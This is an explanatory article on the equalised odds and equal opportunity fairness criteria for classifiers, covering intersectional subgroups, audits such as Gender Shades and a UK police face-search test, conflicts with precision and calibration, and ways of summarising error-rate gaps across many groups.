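# Equalised odds and equal opportunity for intersectional subgroups, and how error-rate gaps change as groups are split

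## Predictions, true outcomes and the groups being compared

Equal opportunity and equalised odds are two statistical criteria for judging whether a classifier, a rule that sorts people into two classes, makes its mistakes evenly across groups such as women and men. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed both in 2016. Most early work on such criteria looked at one attribute at a time, such as sex or race. Later work examined groups defined by several attributes together, such as Black women. This raises the mathematical question of how differences in error rates change when large groups are split into smaller ones. It also raises a practical problem, because small groups supply little data. Understanding either issue requires a few definitions, most of which specify which people to count.

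### Four counts and five rates

A classifier uses known information about a person to predict something unknown. For example, a bank might use an applicant's income and credit history to predict whether they will repay a loan. In the notation of *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, $Y$ is the true outcome and $\hat Y$ is the prediction, and each equals 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). "Positive" can stand for something welcome, like repaying a loan, or unwelcome, like a match in a police search.

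Two possible predictions and two possible outcomes make four kinds of case. Here they are for an invented lender with 1,000 applicants:

| | Repaid ($Y=1$) | Defaulted ($Y=0$) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to repay ($\hat Y=1$) | 480 true positives | 100 false positives | 580 |
| Predicted to default ($\hat Y=0$) | 120 false negatives | 300 true negatives | 420 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

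All the rates that matter below come from these counts:

| Measure | Denominator: which people? | Numerator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | the 600 who repaid | 480 whom the classifier predicted to repay | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | the 400 who defaulted | 100 whom the classifier predicted to repay | 25% |
| Precision | the 580 predicted to repay | 480 who did repay | 83% |
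| Accuracy | all 1,000 | 780 correct predictions | 78% |
| Base rate | all 1,000 | 600 who repaid | 60% |

TPR and precision have the same numerator, the 480 true positives, and people often confuse them. The denominator is everyone who repaid for TPR and everyone the classifier approved for precision. Hardt and colleagues built their criteria from the first two rows. Equal opportunity requires the same TPR in every group, and equalised odds also requires the same FPR.

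Accuracy is the most familiar of the measures but can be the least informative. *Classification* gives the example of a classifier that always predicts that a person will have no fatal traffic accident next year. It is right about nearly everyone because fatal accidents are rare, but it has a TPR of zero and is useless for telling who is at risk.

Unlike the other four, the base rate describes the people, not the classifier. It can vary a great deal between groups. In Adult, a widely used extract from the 1994 US census, 30% of white men had an income above $50,000, compared with 6% of Black women (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019, *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*). Such differences affect precision and accuracy even when the classifier's TPR and FPR stay the same. Suppose the invented lender has a second group of 1,000 applicants, of whom only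 200 repay, and that TPR is again 80% and FPR again 25%. Then there are 160 true positives and 200 false positives, and precision drops from 83% to 44%.

Many classifiers first compute a score and then predict "positive" for everyone above some threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives and usually fewer true positives too, so choosing a threshold means trading a lower false positive rate against a higher true positive rate.

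### Attributes, cells and the number of groups

A protected attribute is a characteristic that has been a basis for unjustified and systematically adverse treatment. United States law recognises several, including race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth. A single-attribute group, such as women, consists of everyone with the same value of one protected attribute. An intersectional subgroup, or cell, consists of everyone with the same values of several attributes, such as Black women, or Black women over 40 if age is included. For a given set of attributes, each person belongs to exactly one cell but to several single-attribute groups.

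Refinement, or splitting, replaces groups with smaller groups nested inside them. Coarsening, or merging, is the reverse. Splitting women and men by race (using two racial categories for simplicity) gives the same four subgroups as splitting Black people and white people by sex. But splitting can't turn the pair "women, men" into the pair "Black people, white people", because Black people and white people each include both women and men. So a claim about what happens "when groups get finer" applies to the step from women to Black women, but not to the step from women to Black people.

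Splitting a group also splits the denominators of its rates. Splitting women by race, for example, divides the women who repaid their loans into Black women and white women, and the TPR for Black women is calculated only from the Black women who repaid. If nobody in a subgroup repaid, its TPR is undefined.

With $M$ attributes of two values each, there are $2^M$ cells. Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023), in *Intersectional Fairness*, picture the cells as the corners of a hypercube, the generalisation of a square or cube to any number of dimensions. For sex and race, the hypercube is a square whose four corners are the cells and whose four sides are the single-attribute groups. For example, the side joining Black women to white women represents women.

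To name a group at any level, go through the attributes one by one and, for each, pick the first value, pick the second, or leave it open. That is three choices made $M$ times, so there are $3^M$ groups in all, counting the whole population (every attribute left open) as one of them. Sorted by the number $K$ of attributes left open, the same total is

$$\sum_{K=0}^{M} \binom{M}{K}\, 2^{M-K} = 3^M .$$

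Three binary attributes give 8 cells, 12 groups that fix two attributes, 6 that fix one, and the whole population, for a total of 27 groups. Ten binary attributes give 1,024 cells and 59,049 groups in total. When attributes have more than two values, the number of cells is still the product of the numbers of values, and the number of groups at all levels is the product after adding one to each of those numbers.

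Splitting a dataset into more groups means fewer people in each. Adult's training set has about 32,000 people, but more than 85% of them are white, and Morina and colleagues note that this leaves only hundreds in the smallest minority groups. Any further split by sex and age, and then by true outcome, divides those hundreds into smaller groups still.

### From Crenshaw to the auditing of classifiers

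The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term *intersectionality* in the 1980s, though the ideas behind it are older. It grew out of the observation that sexism and racism have intertwined effects, so that together they harm Black women more than the sum of their separate effects (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, 2018). Patricia Hill Collins helped popularise the term in the 1990s, and scholars extended it to nationality, sexual orientation, disability and class.

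Every definition for groups also applies to cells, because several attributes can be combined into a single attribute with many values. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make this point but warn that combining attributes does not address intersectionality itself, meaning the distinctive disadvantages that members of several protected categories may face. In Foulds and colleagues' reading of intersectionality theory, group differences in recorded "merit" or "risk" often result from unfair social processes, which is a problem for any measure that treats the recorded outcome as the truth. Machine learning has mostly taken a narrower lesson from Crenshaw, that one should examine results within each cell.

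An audit of commercial software gave that lesson its best-known numbers. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a face is female or male. The existing collections of test photographs suited them badly, since 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. So they assembled their own, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist supplied the definitive skin ratings on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru called types I to III lighter and types IV to VI darker. These are the error rates they found in the spring of 2017, in per cent:

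| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The error rate is the share of each group that the product misclassified, or 100% minus accuracy. (The paper labels it as one minus precision, but the figures for cells combine into the figures for larger groups as shares of people would.) For IBM, the gap was 14.7 percentage points between women and men, 19.2 between darker and lighter faces, and 34.4 between the best and worst of the four cells.

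Face++ had an error rate 11.8 points higher on darker faces than on lighter ones, but the whole difference came from women. Among men, the error rate was 0.7% for darker faces and 0.8% for lighter ones. A reader who saw only the overall comparison might wrongly conclude that the product had trouble with dark skin in general.

Image quality is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had consistent portraits and a wide range of skin types. Darker women again had by far the highest error rates, from 23.8% to 36.0%. Skin colour alone may not be the cause either, they added, since it may go along with facial geometry or styles of presentation that were scarce in the training data.

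In the *Gender Shades* audit, sex is both what the software predicts and one of the attributes that define the groups. A group of women contains nobody whose true outcome is "male", so the only possible mistake in that group is labelling a woman as male. The audit therefore compares accuracy and cannot test equalised odds, which requires people with both true outcomes in every group. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found that all three companies released new versions within seven months and that error rates for darker women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points.

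A more recent test does have both kinds of error in every group. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the face-search software in the United Kingdom's Police National Database. Testers searched for photographs of 401 volunteers in a collection of about 180,000 images. The TPR was the share of searches that returned the right person, among searches for people who were in the collection. The FPR was the share that returned somebody, among searches for people who were not. At a match threshold of 0.8, the FPRs were these, in per cent:

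| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Black | 9.9 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| White | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| All three | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Three ethnic categories and two sexes make six cells and, by the rule above, $(3+1)\times(2+1)=12$ groups, one for each number in the table. In the right-hand column, the rate for Black people is twice the overall rate of 2.7%, but the rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women, the reverse of the pattern among Black people, although that difference could easily be chance. The table groups searches by the person in the submitted photograph, but a false match harms someone already in the database, who may become a suspect. Most of the people the software returned, though not all, belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the photograph.

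At the stricter threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, so every group had the same FPR, but the overall TPR fell to 91.9%. The TPR was 92.9% for women and 90.8% for men, a difference the National Physical Laboratory found statistically insignificant. Across the cells, it ranged from 83.0% for Black men to 99.0% for Asian men. Comparing only women with men would therefore show a gap of about two points and miss the gap of sixteen points between the highest and lowest cells.

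A classifier whose error rates look similar for women and men, and similar for Black people and white people, may still have different error rates for Black women. In both tests, the largest gap grew as the groups became finer, except where it was zero throughout. In general, splitting groups can widen the largest gap in TPR, FPR, precision or accuracy, or leave it unchanged, but can never narrow it. Other ways of summarising the differences between groups can behave differently.

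## Equal opportunity and equalised odds as Hardt, Price and Srebro defined them

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro wanted a test for discrimination that an outsider could run. Companies often keep secret how they compute their scores, so the test uses only each person's protected attribute $A$, true outcome $Y$ and predicted outcome $\hat Y$.

### The definitions

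A classifier satisfies equalised odds if $\hat Y$ and $A$ are independent conditional on $Y$. In other words, among people with the same true outcome, knowing someone's group gives no help in guessing what the classifier predicted for them. When outcomes and predictions are both yes-or-no, this means

$$\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid A=a,\,Y=y\}=\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid A=a',\,Y=y\}$$

for every pair of groups $a$ and $a'$ and for both values of $y$. Setting $y=1$ gives equal TPRs, and setting $y=0$ gives equal FPRs. Equal opportunity is the equation for $y=1$ alone.

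Hardt and his co-authors had in mind cases where $Y=1$ is the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. Equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. It doesn't limit how often the lender approves people who will default. When a positive prediction is unwelcome, as when a court's software flags a defendant as likely to reoffend, a mistake does most harm to people who would not reoffend, so the matching requirement is an equal FPR. *Relative notions of fairness*, a later chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, defends constraining only one error rate on the grounds that, in most settings, wrongly denying someone freedom or opportunity matters more than wrongly being lenient.

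Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) allow the attribute $A$ to take values "in any space", and their case study compares four racial groups. Intersectional cells can therefore be the values of one combined attribute, without a new criterion. With $m$ cells, equal opportunity requires $m-1$ equations and equalised odds requires $2(m-1)$, so the 1,024 cells made by ten binary attributes give 2,046 equations for equalised odds. Despite this generality, researchers often write the definition for a single attribute with two values. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, list it that way and add that extending it to several attributes takes manual design.

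Hardt and colleagues assumed that the true rates are known, because a binary attribute, outcome and prediction have only eight joint probabilities, which can be estimated very accurately from a reasonably balanced dataset. That justification no longer holds with 1,024 cells, where there are 4,096 joint probabilities to estimate.

The definition also covers scores. A score $R$ satisfies equalised odds if it is independent of $A$ given $Y$. Any classifier that applies a single threshold to such a score also satisfies equalised odds, because its output depends only on $R$. But equal error rates at one threshold do not guarantee equal error rates at another. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of police face search, every group had the same FPR at a threshold of 0.9, but not at 0.8.

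ROC curves are the usual way to picture equalised odds. A group's curve plots its TPR against its FPR as the threshold moves. A score satisfies equalised odds when each threshold puts every group at the same point. If groups share a curve but reach a given point at different thresholds, a separate threshold for each group equalises their error rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro gave a general method for adjusting a finished classifier or score to satisfy equalised odds, using some randomness where necessary.

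### The case against demographic parity

In 2016, the main alternative to equalised odds and equal opportunity was demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro make two arguments against it, both building on earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others.

One objection to demographic parity is that it does not ensure fairness. It requires the classifier to select the same share of each group but does not constrain which people it selects. Imagine two groups of 1,000 loan applicants, each with 600 people who would repay, and a lender that approves 500 from each. In the first group the lender chooses carefully, and 480 of the 500 repay. In the second it chooses at random, and 300 repay. Demographic parity holds, yet an applicant who would repay has an 80% chance of approval in the first group and a 50% chance in the second. This can happen without malice if the lender has little data about one of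 the groups.

The other argument runs as follows:

1. If base rates differ, a perfect predictor ($\hat Y=Y$) selects different shares of each group.
2. Demographic parity therefore rules out the perfect predictor.
3. A perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory, since it only reports what actually happens.
4. So demographic parity rules out something innocent, and it may sacrifice a great deal of accuracy to do so.

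Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, quote a theorem that sets a lower limit on the accuracy sacrificed. The share of a group that a classifier selects can differ from the group's base rate by no more than the classifier's error rate on that group. So if a classifier selects the same share of two groups, its error rates on them must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. With base rates of 60% and 20%, the two error rates total at least 40 percentage points, so at least one of them is 20% or more.

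Hardt and colleagues also studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, along with data on race and later defaults. When they applied one threshold to everyone, Black people who would not have defaulted had a much harder time qualifying for a loan than other people who would not have defaulted. Thresholds that achieved demographic parity, so that the same share of each racial group qualified, made it easier for them than for others who would not have defaulted.

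The numbered argument depends most on step 3, which assumes that the recorded outcome is a fair standard. Defenders of demographic parity can deny that. They can also point out that demographic parity has the practical advantage of requiring no record of true outcomes. According to Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, this advantage is why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it.

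An organisation usually cannot satisfy both criteria. If a group's base rate is $p$, the classifier selects a share

$$\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p$$

of it. When two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the shares selected differ by $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$ times the difference in base rates. That is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, and a classifier whose TPR equals its FPR is useless. Bargh and colleagues give the example of a bank whose older applicants repay their mortgages 33% of the time and whose younger applicants repay 10% of the time. Its classifier shortlists 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both age groups. It meets both criteria, and the bank would do as well by drawing lots.

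### The case for equal error rates

Equalised odds avoids both problems. A perfect predictor always satisfies it, because its TPR is 100% and its FPR is zero in every group. The lender who drew names from a hat fails it, because the TPRs differ between the groups (80% and 50%).

A further argument for equal opportunity is that it gives lenders an incentive to collect better data. Suppose a lender's score barely separates repayers from defaulters in some small group. If the lender only maximises profit, it may approve few people in that group, and the creditworthy members lose out. Equal opportunity requires it to approve as large a share of repayers there as in any other group. With a poor score, that means approving many defaulters as well. The losses then fall on the lender, which, unlike the applicants, can improve the score by collecting better data.

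Equalised odds puts more pressure on the lender than equal opportunity does, because the lender must also keep the FPR equal across groups. It cannot make up for a weak score in one group by approving more defaulters there. It has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the hardest group, and Hardt and colleagues observed that the resulting loss does not shrink in proportion to that group's size. They considered this a strength, but it is also a drawback when the groups are intersectional subgroups, because the hardest one to predict may contain very few people.

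The incentive argument has limits, because better data cannot always close a gap. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of borrowers who default mainly because they unexpectedly lose their jobs. If one group holds more precarious jobs and nobody can foresee the layoffs, no amount of research by the lender will equalise the error rates.

A decision-maker can also improve an error rate without treating anyone better. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) considers judges who detain high-risk defendants before trial, where a false positive is a detained person who would not have reoffended. If many more low-risk Black defendants enter the system and judges release all of them, the number of false positives stays the same but the number of people who would not reoffend rises. The FPR for Black defendants therefore falls, though no one who was wrongly detained benefits. Making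 the risk estimates for a group less accurate can also lower its FPR, and people are then detained because of chance rather than because they are dangerous. An equal FPR is therefore weak evidence that two groups fare equally well.

### Equal error rates with unequal precision

Precision and accuracy depend on the base rate $p$ as well as on TPR and FPR:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\text{TPR}\cdot p+(1-\text{FPR})(1-p).$$

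Take a classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in each of three groups. It satisfies equalised odds, but the other measures vary:

| Base rate | True positives per 1,000 people | False positives per 1,000 people | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 85% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 88% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 89% |

Precision falls because a group with a lower base rate has fewer people who can be true positives and more who can be false positives. In the last row, most positive predictions are wrong.

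Accuracy moves in the opposite direction here. It is the average of the classifier's success rates on positives (80%) and negatives (90%), weighted by how many of each the group contains, so a group with more negatives scores higher. If both success rates were 90%, accuracy would be 90% in every group. In their 2016 paper, Hardt, Price and Srebro loosely remark that equalised odds "enforces that the accuracy is equally high in all demographics", which is true for people with the same outcome but not for whole groups. Zhao and colleagues treat equal accuracy as a separate criterion and designed a training method to pursue it alongside equalised odds.

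The trouble with precision runs deeper. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the quantities obey the identity

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

The conflict between equalised odds and equal precision follows from writing the ratio of false positives to true positives in two ways. It equals $(1-\text{precision})/\text{precision}$, and it also equals $\text{FPR}(1-p)/(\text{TPR}\cdot p)$, where $p$ is the base rate. Equating the two gives $\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, only the first factor on the right differs between them, so TPR and FPR cannot both be equal. The useful exception is a classifier with no false positives, which has a precision of 100% at any base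 rate.

This result showed that both sides could be right about the numbers in the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants had twice the FPR of white defendants, whereas the tool's designers had aimed at equal precision. Chouldechova pointed out that the recorded rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Those rates make the factor $p/(1-p)$ about 1.6 times as large for Black defendants. If precision and TPR had both been equal, their FPR would therefore have been about 1.6 times as high. Their TPR was in fact higher, which raised the FPR further.

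The same conflict affects scores. A score is calibrated if, for instance, 30% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.3 turn out to be positive. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, compared calibration with the requirement that people with the same true outcome receive the same average score in every group. Let $u$ be the average score of positives and $v$ that of negatives. In a calibrated group the average score of all members equals the base rate, so $pu+(1-p)v=p$, which rearranges to

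$$v=\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-u).$$

If $u$ and $v$ are the same in two groups with different base rates, the only solution is perfect prediction, $u=1$ and $v=0$.

The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score applied to two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.5, precision is 73% in the first group and 69% in the second, but the FPRs are 27% and 9%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 raises its FPR to 27% and makes the TPRs nearly equal. Chouldechova's identity implies that precision in that group then drops to about 54%, nearly 20 points below the first group's.

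Finer groups tend to worsen the conflict, because their base rates can differ more. In criminal justice, according to the philosophical critique *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), base rates differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups. Base rates will therefore vary more across groups that combine race and sex than across groups based on race alone. In the Adult data, the base rates are 30% for white men and 6% for Black women, so a classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% for both groups would have a precision of 77% for white men and 34% for Black women.

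Whether to tolerate a gap in precision or in the false positive rate (FPR) is not a mathematical question. A judge who wants a "high risk" label to mean the same thing for every defendant cares about equal precision, while defendants who would not reoffend care about equal FPRs because they want the same chance of avoiding that label. *Relative notions of fairness* treats this conflict as a moral dilemma that the statistics only reveal. That seems right, because human judges who predict imperfectly face the same trade-off.

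### Two causal stories with identical statistics

Hardt, Price and Srebro called a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the attribute, the outcome and the prediction or score. Equalised odds, demographic parity and equal precision are all oblivious. Hardt and his co-authors proved a serious limitation of their own approach by constructing two situations that look morally different but that no oblivious criterion can distinguish.

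To put their construction in terms of lending, let $A$ be 1 for a better-off group and −1 for a worse-off group of equal size, and let $Y$ be 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default. In both situations, 88% of the better-off group and 12% of the worse-off group repay.

In the first situation, the lender sees each applicant's financial record, $X_2$, which equals the true outcome, $Y$, plus standard normal noise. Among people with the same true outcome, the record is unrelated to group, so using it alone satisfies equalised odds. But the lender can predict better by also using the applicant's group, $A$, or a stand-in for it such as a great-great-grandfather's profession, although this looks like profiling. The most accurate score is $R^*=X_2+A$.

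In the second situation, the lender sees each applicant's wealth, $X_3$. The groups differ in wealth, but the chance of repayment depends on wealth alone:

$$\Pr\{Y=1\mid X_3=x\}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}.$$

The most accurate score, $R^*=X_3$, does not use group membership but violates equalised odds. To satisfy the criterion, the lender would have to use $X_3-A$, which raises the scores of the worse-off group and lowers those of the better-off group.

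With a suitable distribution of wealth in each group, $A$, $Y$ and $R^*$ have the same joint distribution in both situations. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, have $R^*=0$, so each has a 50% chance of repaying. In the first situation, the applicant from the worse-off group needed a record of 1 to get that score, while the applicant from the better-off group needed only −1. In the second, they are equally wealthy. Because the joint distribution is the same, a score that fails an oblivious test in one situation must also fail it in the other. Even a dataset containing all the features would not be enough to tell the situations apart without assumptions about what the features mean and what causes what.

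Hardt and colleagues replied with a narrower claim, that checking a system for equalised odds cannot prove it fair or unfair. A violation is a reason to investigate, which requires knowledge of the field. This reply helps an auditor decide where to look, but it gives little help to a regulator who wants a pass/fail threshold.

Another option is to use criteria that refer to causes directly. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) separates "associative" criteria such as equalised odds from causal ones. Counterfactual fairness, for instance, requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had their protected attribute been different. Such a criterion can distinguish the lending stories, but only for someone who already knows which one is true. Foulds and colleagues remark that a correct causal model is generally very hard to obtain even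 for a whole population, and counterfactual fairness needs a model that is accurate for individuals.

### Unjust outcomes and mislabelled outcomes

Equalised odds takes $Y$ as its standard, and critics object that $Y$ may itself be the product of injustice. Foulds and his co-authors give the example of university admissions, where poverty, racism and chronic stress lower some students' grades. A classifier that predicts grades perfectly satisfies equalised odds but reproduces those differences. They call such criteria weak from a civil rights perspective, because equal error rates concern how reliable the predictions are, not who gets the places. In their view, predicting grades is a statistical problem but deciding whom to admit is a policy question, so accuracy need not be the main goal.

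The objection defeats step 3 of the argument against demographic parity wherever outcomes have unjust causes, because a perfect predictor can pass on earlier discrimination. But it does not follow that decision-makers should always ignore the outcome. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that judging people as they would have been without past oppression could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it. A university can offer extra teaching to a student whose school was poor, but a bank has fewer ways to make a borrower solvent.

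Foulds and colleagues also concede that error-rate criteria remain suitable where incorrect predictions themselves cause the harm, as in the *Gender Shades* audit of face-analysis software. Nobody is more or less qualified to have their face recognised, so no difference in merit could justify a higher error rate for darker-skinned women. Many of the best-known intersectional audits concern tasks of this kind, and the objection is weak in those cases.

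Hardt, Price and Srebro warned that measurements of the outcome may be unreliable or biased. Mislabelling, which makes $Y$ differ from what happened, is a separate problem from real differences in outcomes that have unjust causes. The measured TPR can go down, go up or stay the same, depending on who gets mislabelled.

Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 reoffend, and that the classifier flags 160 of them and 80 of the other 800. Its TPR is 80% and its FPR is 10%. Here is what an auditor would measure with three kinds of faulty record:

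| What the records get wrong | Measured TPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 10% |
| They list 80 innocent people, chosen at random, as reoffenders | 60% | 10% |
| They miss half of the reoffenders, chosen at random | 80% | 18% |
| They miss half of the reoffenders whom the classifier did not flag | 89% | 10% |

In the second row, the auditor finds 280 recorded reoffenders. The classifier flagged 160 of the 200 who did reoffend and, at its FPR of 10%, 8 of the 80 who did not, so the auditor calculates a TPR of 168/280, or 60%, instead of the true 80%. If another group's records were correct, the auditor would report a 20-point TPR gap between groups that the classifier treats identically.

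The last row is more worrying because the error makes the classifier look better than it is. This could happen if the police watch people with high scores more closely and so catch more of their offences. The classifier missed 40 reoffenders, but the records show only 20 of them, so the TPR appears to be 160 out of 180. A lender's problem is even more basic, because it never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. In all these cases, equalising the measured rates could make the true rates unequal. Fixing this requires better evidence about outcomes, which adjusting the classifier can't provide.

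### "Equality of opportunity" in political philosophy

The name "equal opportunity" comes from a much older debate in philosophy. Philosophers disagree about which obstacles make opportunities unequal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* arranges their views from formal to substantive. The most formal views rule out legal barriers, and slightly less formal ones also rule out discrimination and nepotism. A meritocratic view adds that the best-qualified candidate should get the position. On substantive views, it also matters whether people had a fair chance to become qualified.

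The statistical criterion comes closest to the meritocratic view, with the true outcome standing in for merit. The match is loose because meritocracy concerns how a selector treats each candidate, whereas the statistical criterion constrains only group averages. A lender who refuses a random fifth of the creditworthy applicants in every group satisfies the criterion, though those applicants could reasonably complain.

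The criterion differs more from substantive views of equal opportunity. Bernard Williams imagined a society that recruits its prestigious warriors by testing physical strength. The test is open to everyone, but only the rich eat well enough to pass it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 rich candidates are strong enough and 20 of 1,000 poor candidates are. If the recruiters accept 80% of the strong candidates from each class, they take 400 rich recruits and 16 poor ones. The TPRs are equal, but Williams's complaint still applies. This society would also violate John Rawls's "fair equality of opportunity", which requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects whatever their class of origin.

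Hardt has since become more cautious about the moral basis of the criterion. In *Relative notions of fairness*, he, Barocas and Narayanan concede that equality of error rates is the hardest of the main statistical criteria to connect rigorously to any moral notion. They offer a more modest defence, treating error rates as a rough measure of burden. When a court wrongly detains people, their families and neighbourhoods suffer too, so a group with a high rate of wrongful detention may fall further behind. On this account, a gap in error rates is a warning that a system may be deepening existing disadvantage. Whether it does is a causal question, and the gap alone does not show what to do about it.

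## Measuring a gap across many subgroups, and choosing the subgroups

A lender comparing the true positive rates (TPRs) of two groups has one gap to measure, the difference between the two rates. Four subgroups have six pairwise gaps, and the 1,024 subgroups formed by ten binary attributes have 523,776. An auditor who wants a single figure has to choose how to summarise these gaps, and the choice can change which of two classifiers appears to treat its groups more equally.

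### Six ways to summarise a gap

Let $r_g$ be the TPR or FPR in group $g$, and $r$ the same rate in the whole population. Let $s_g$ be group $g$'s share of the people who count towards that rate (positives for the TPR, negatives for the FPR).

The simplest summary is the largest gap:

$$\max_g r_g-\min_g r_g .$$

Equalised odds compares true positive rates and false positive rates, so it has two such gaps. Fairlearn, an open-source library for auditing classifiers, computes both and returns the larger, according to its guide *Common fairness metrics*. Only the groups with the highest and lowest rates affect the result, and they may be tiny. The guide's worked example has 18 invented people in three groups. The result is 1.0, the worst possible value, because the false positive rate is 100% in a group with two negatives and 0% in a group with one negative.

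Foulds and colleagues divide rates instead of subtracting them. They started from the 80% rule, an American employment guideline under which it is evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. In place of the fixed threshold they put a sliding scale, $\epsilon$, and called a classifier $\epsilon$-differentially fair if

$$e^{-\epsilon}\le \frac{r_g}{r_h}\le e^{\epsilon}\quad\text{for every pair of groups } g,h .$$

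The smallest $\epsilon$ that works is $\ln(\max_g r_g/\min_g r_g)$, which is zero when all the rates are equal. Foulds and colleagues applied this to selection rates. Morina and colleagues extended it to the TPR and the FPR, and for equalised odds they require the same $\epsilon$ for both. A ratio of exactly 80% corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of about 0.22, but that value is not a special threshold here. According to Fairlearn, the 80% rule has no validity outside American employment law, and even there a violation does not prove discrimination.

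Ratios and differences can rank the same gaps differently. FPRs of 1% and 4% are three points apart but differ by a factor of four, while 30% and 40% are ten points apart with a ratio of only 1.33. A ratio also depends on which event one counts. If two groups have TPRs of 99% and 96%, the ratio is close to 1, yet the classifier misses four times as large a share of the second group's positives. The original definition would detect this gap because it covers every possible prediction, whereas Morina and colleagues' version for the TPR compares only the positive predictions. If a group's rate is zero, as an FPR often is in a small cell, no finite $\epsilon$ bounds the ratio.

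Another approach compares each group with the overall rate:

$$\max_g \lvert r_g-r\rvert .$$

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, treat this as the typical form of a fairness measure. Another option is to add up each group's distance from the overall rate, and Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) describe an index that does this for predicted outcomes in *Achieving Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness by Constructing a Maximal Correlation Latent Space*. Since the overall rate includes every group, a large group pulls the overall rate towards its own. A group that makes up 90% of the people over whom the rate is calculated cannot be more than ten percentage points from the overall rate.

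Comparing each group with everyone else avoids that. If $r_{-g}$ is the rate among people outside the group, then $r=s_g r_g+(1-s_g)r_{-g}$, and so

$$\lvert r_g-r_{-g}\rvert=\frac{\lvert r_g-r\rvert}{1-s_g}.$$

A group's rate can be compared with the overall rate or with the rate for everyone else. The two differences are nearly the same for a small group. When the group makes up half of the people used to calculate the overall rate, its difference from everyone else is twice its difference from the overall rate.

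Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, multiply the distance from the overall rate by the size of the group. Their false positive subgroup fairness requires

$$\Pr[\text{in } g,\ Y=0]\cdot\lvert \mathrm{FPR}_g-\mathrm{FPR}\rvert\le\gamma\quad\text{for every group } g ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. The version for the TPR replaces $Y=0$ with $Y=1$. The weight is the share of the whole population that belongs to the group and has the relevant outcome, so the product has a concrete meaning. Multiplied by the number of people in the population, it gives how many more, or fewer, members of the group receive a positive prediction than would at the overall rate.

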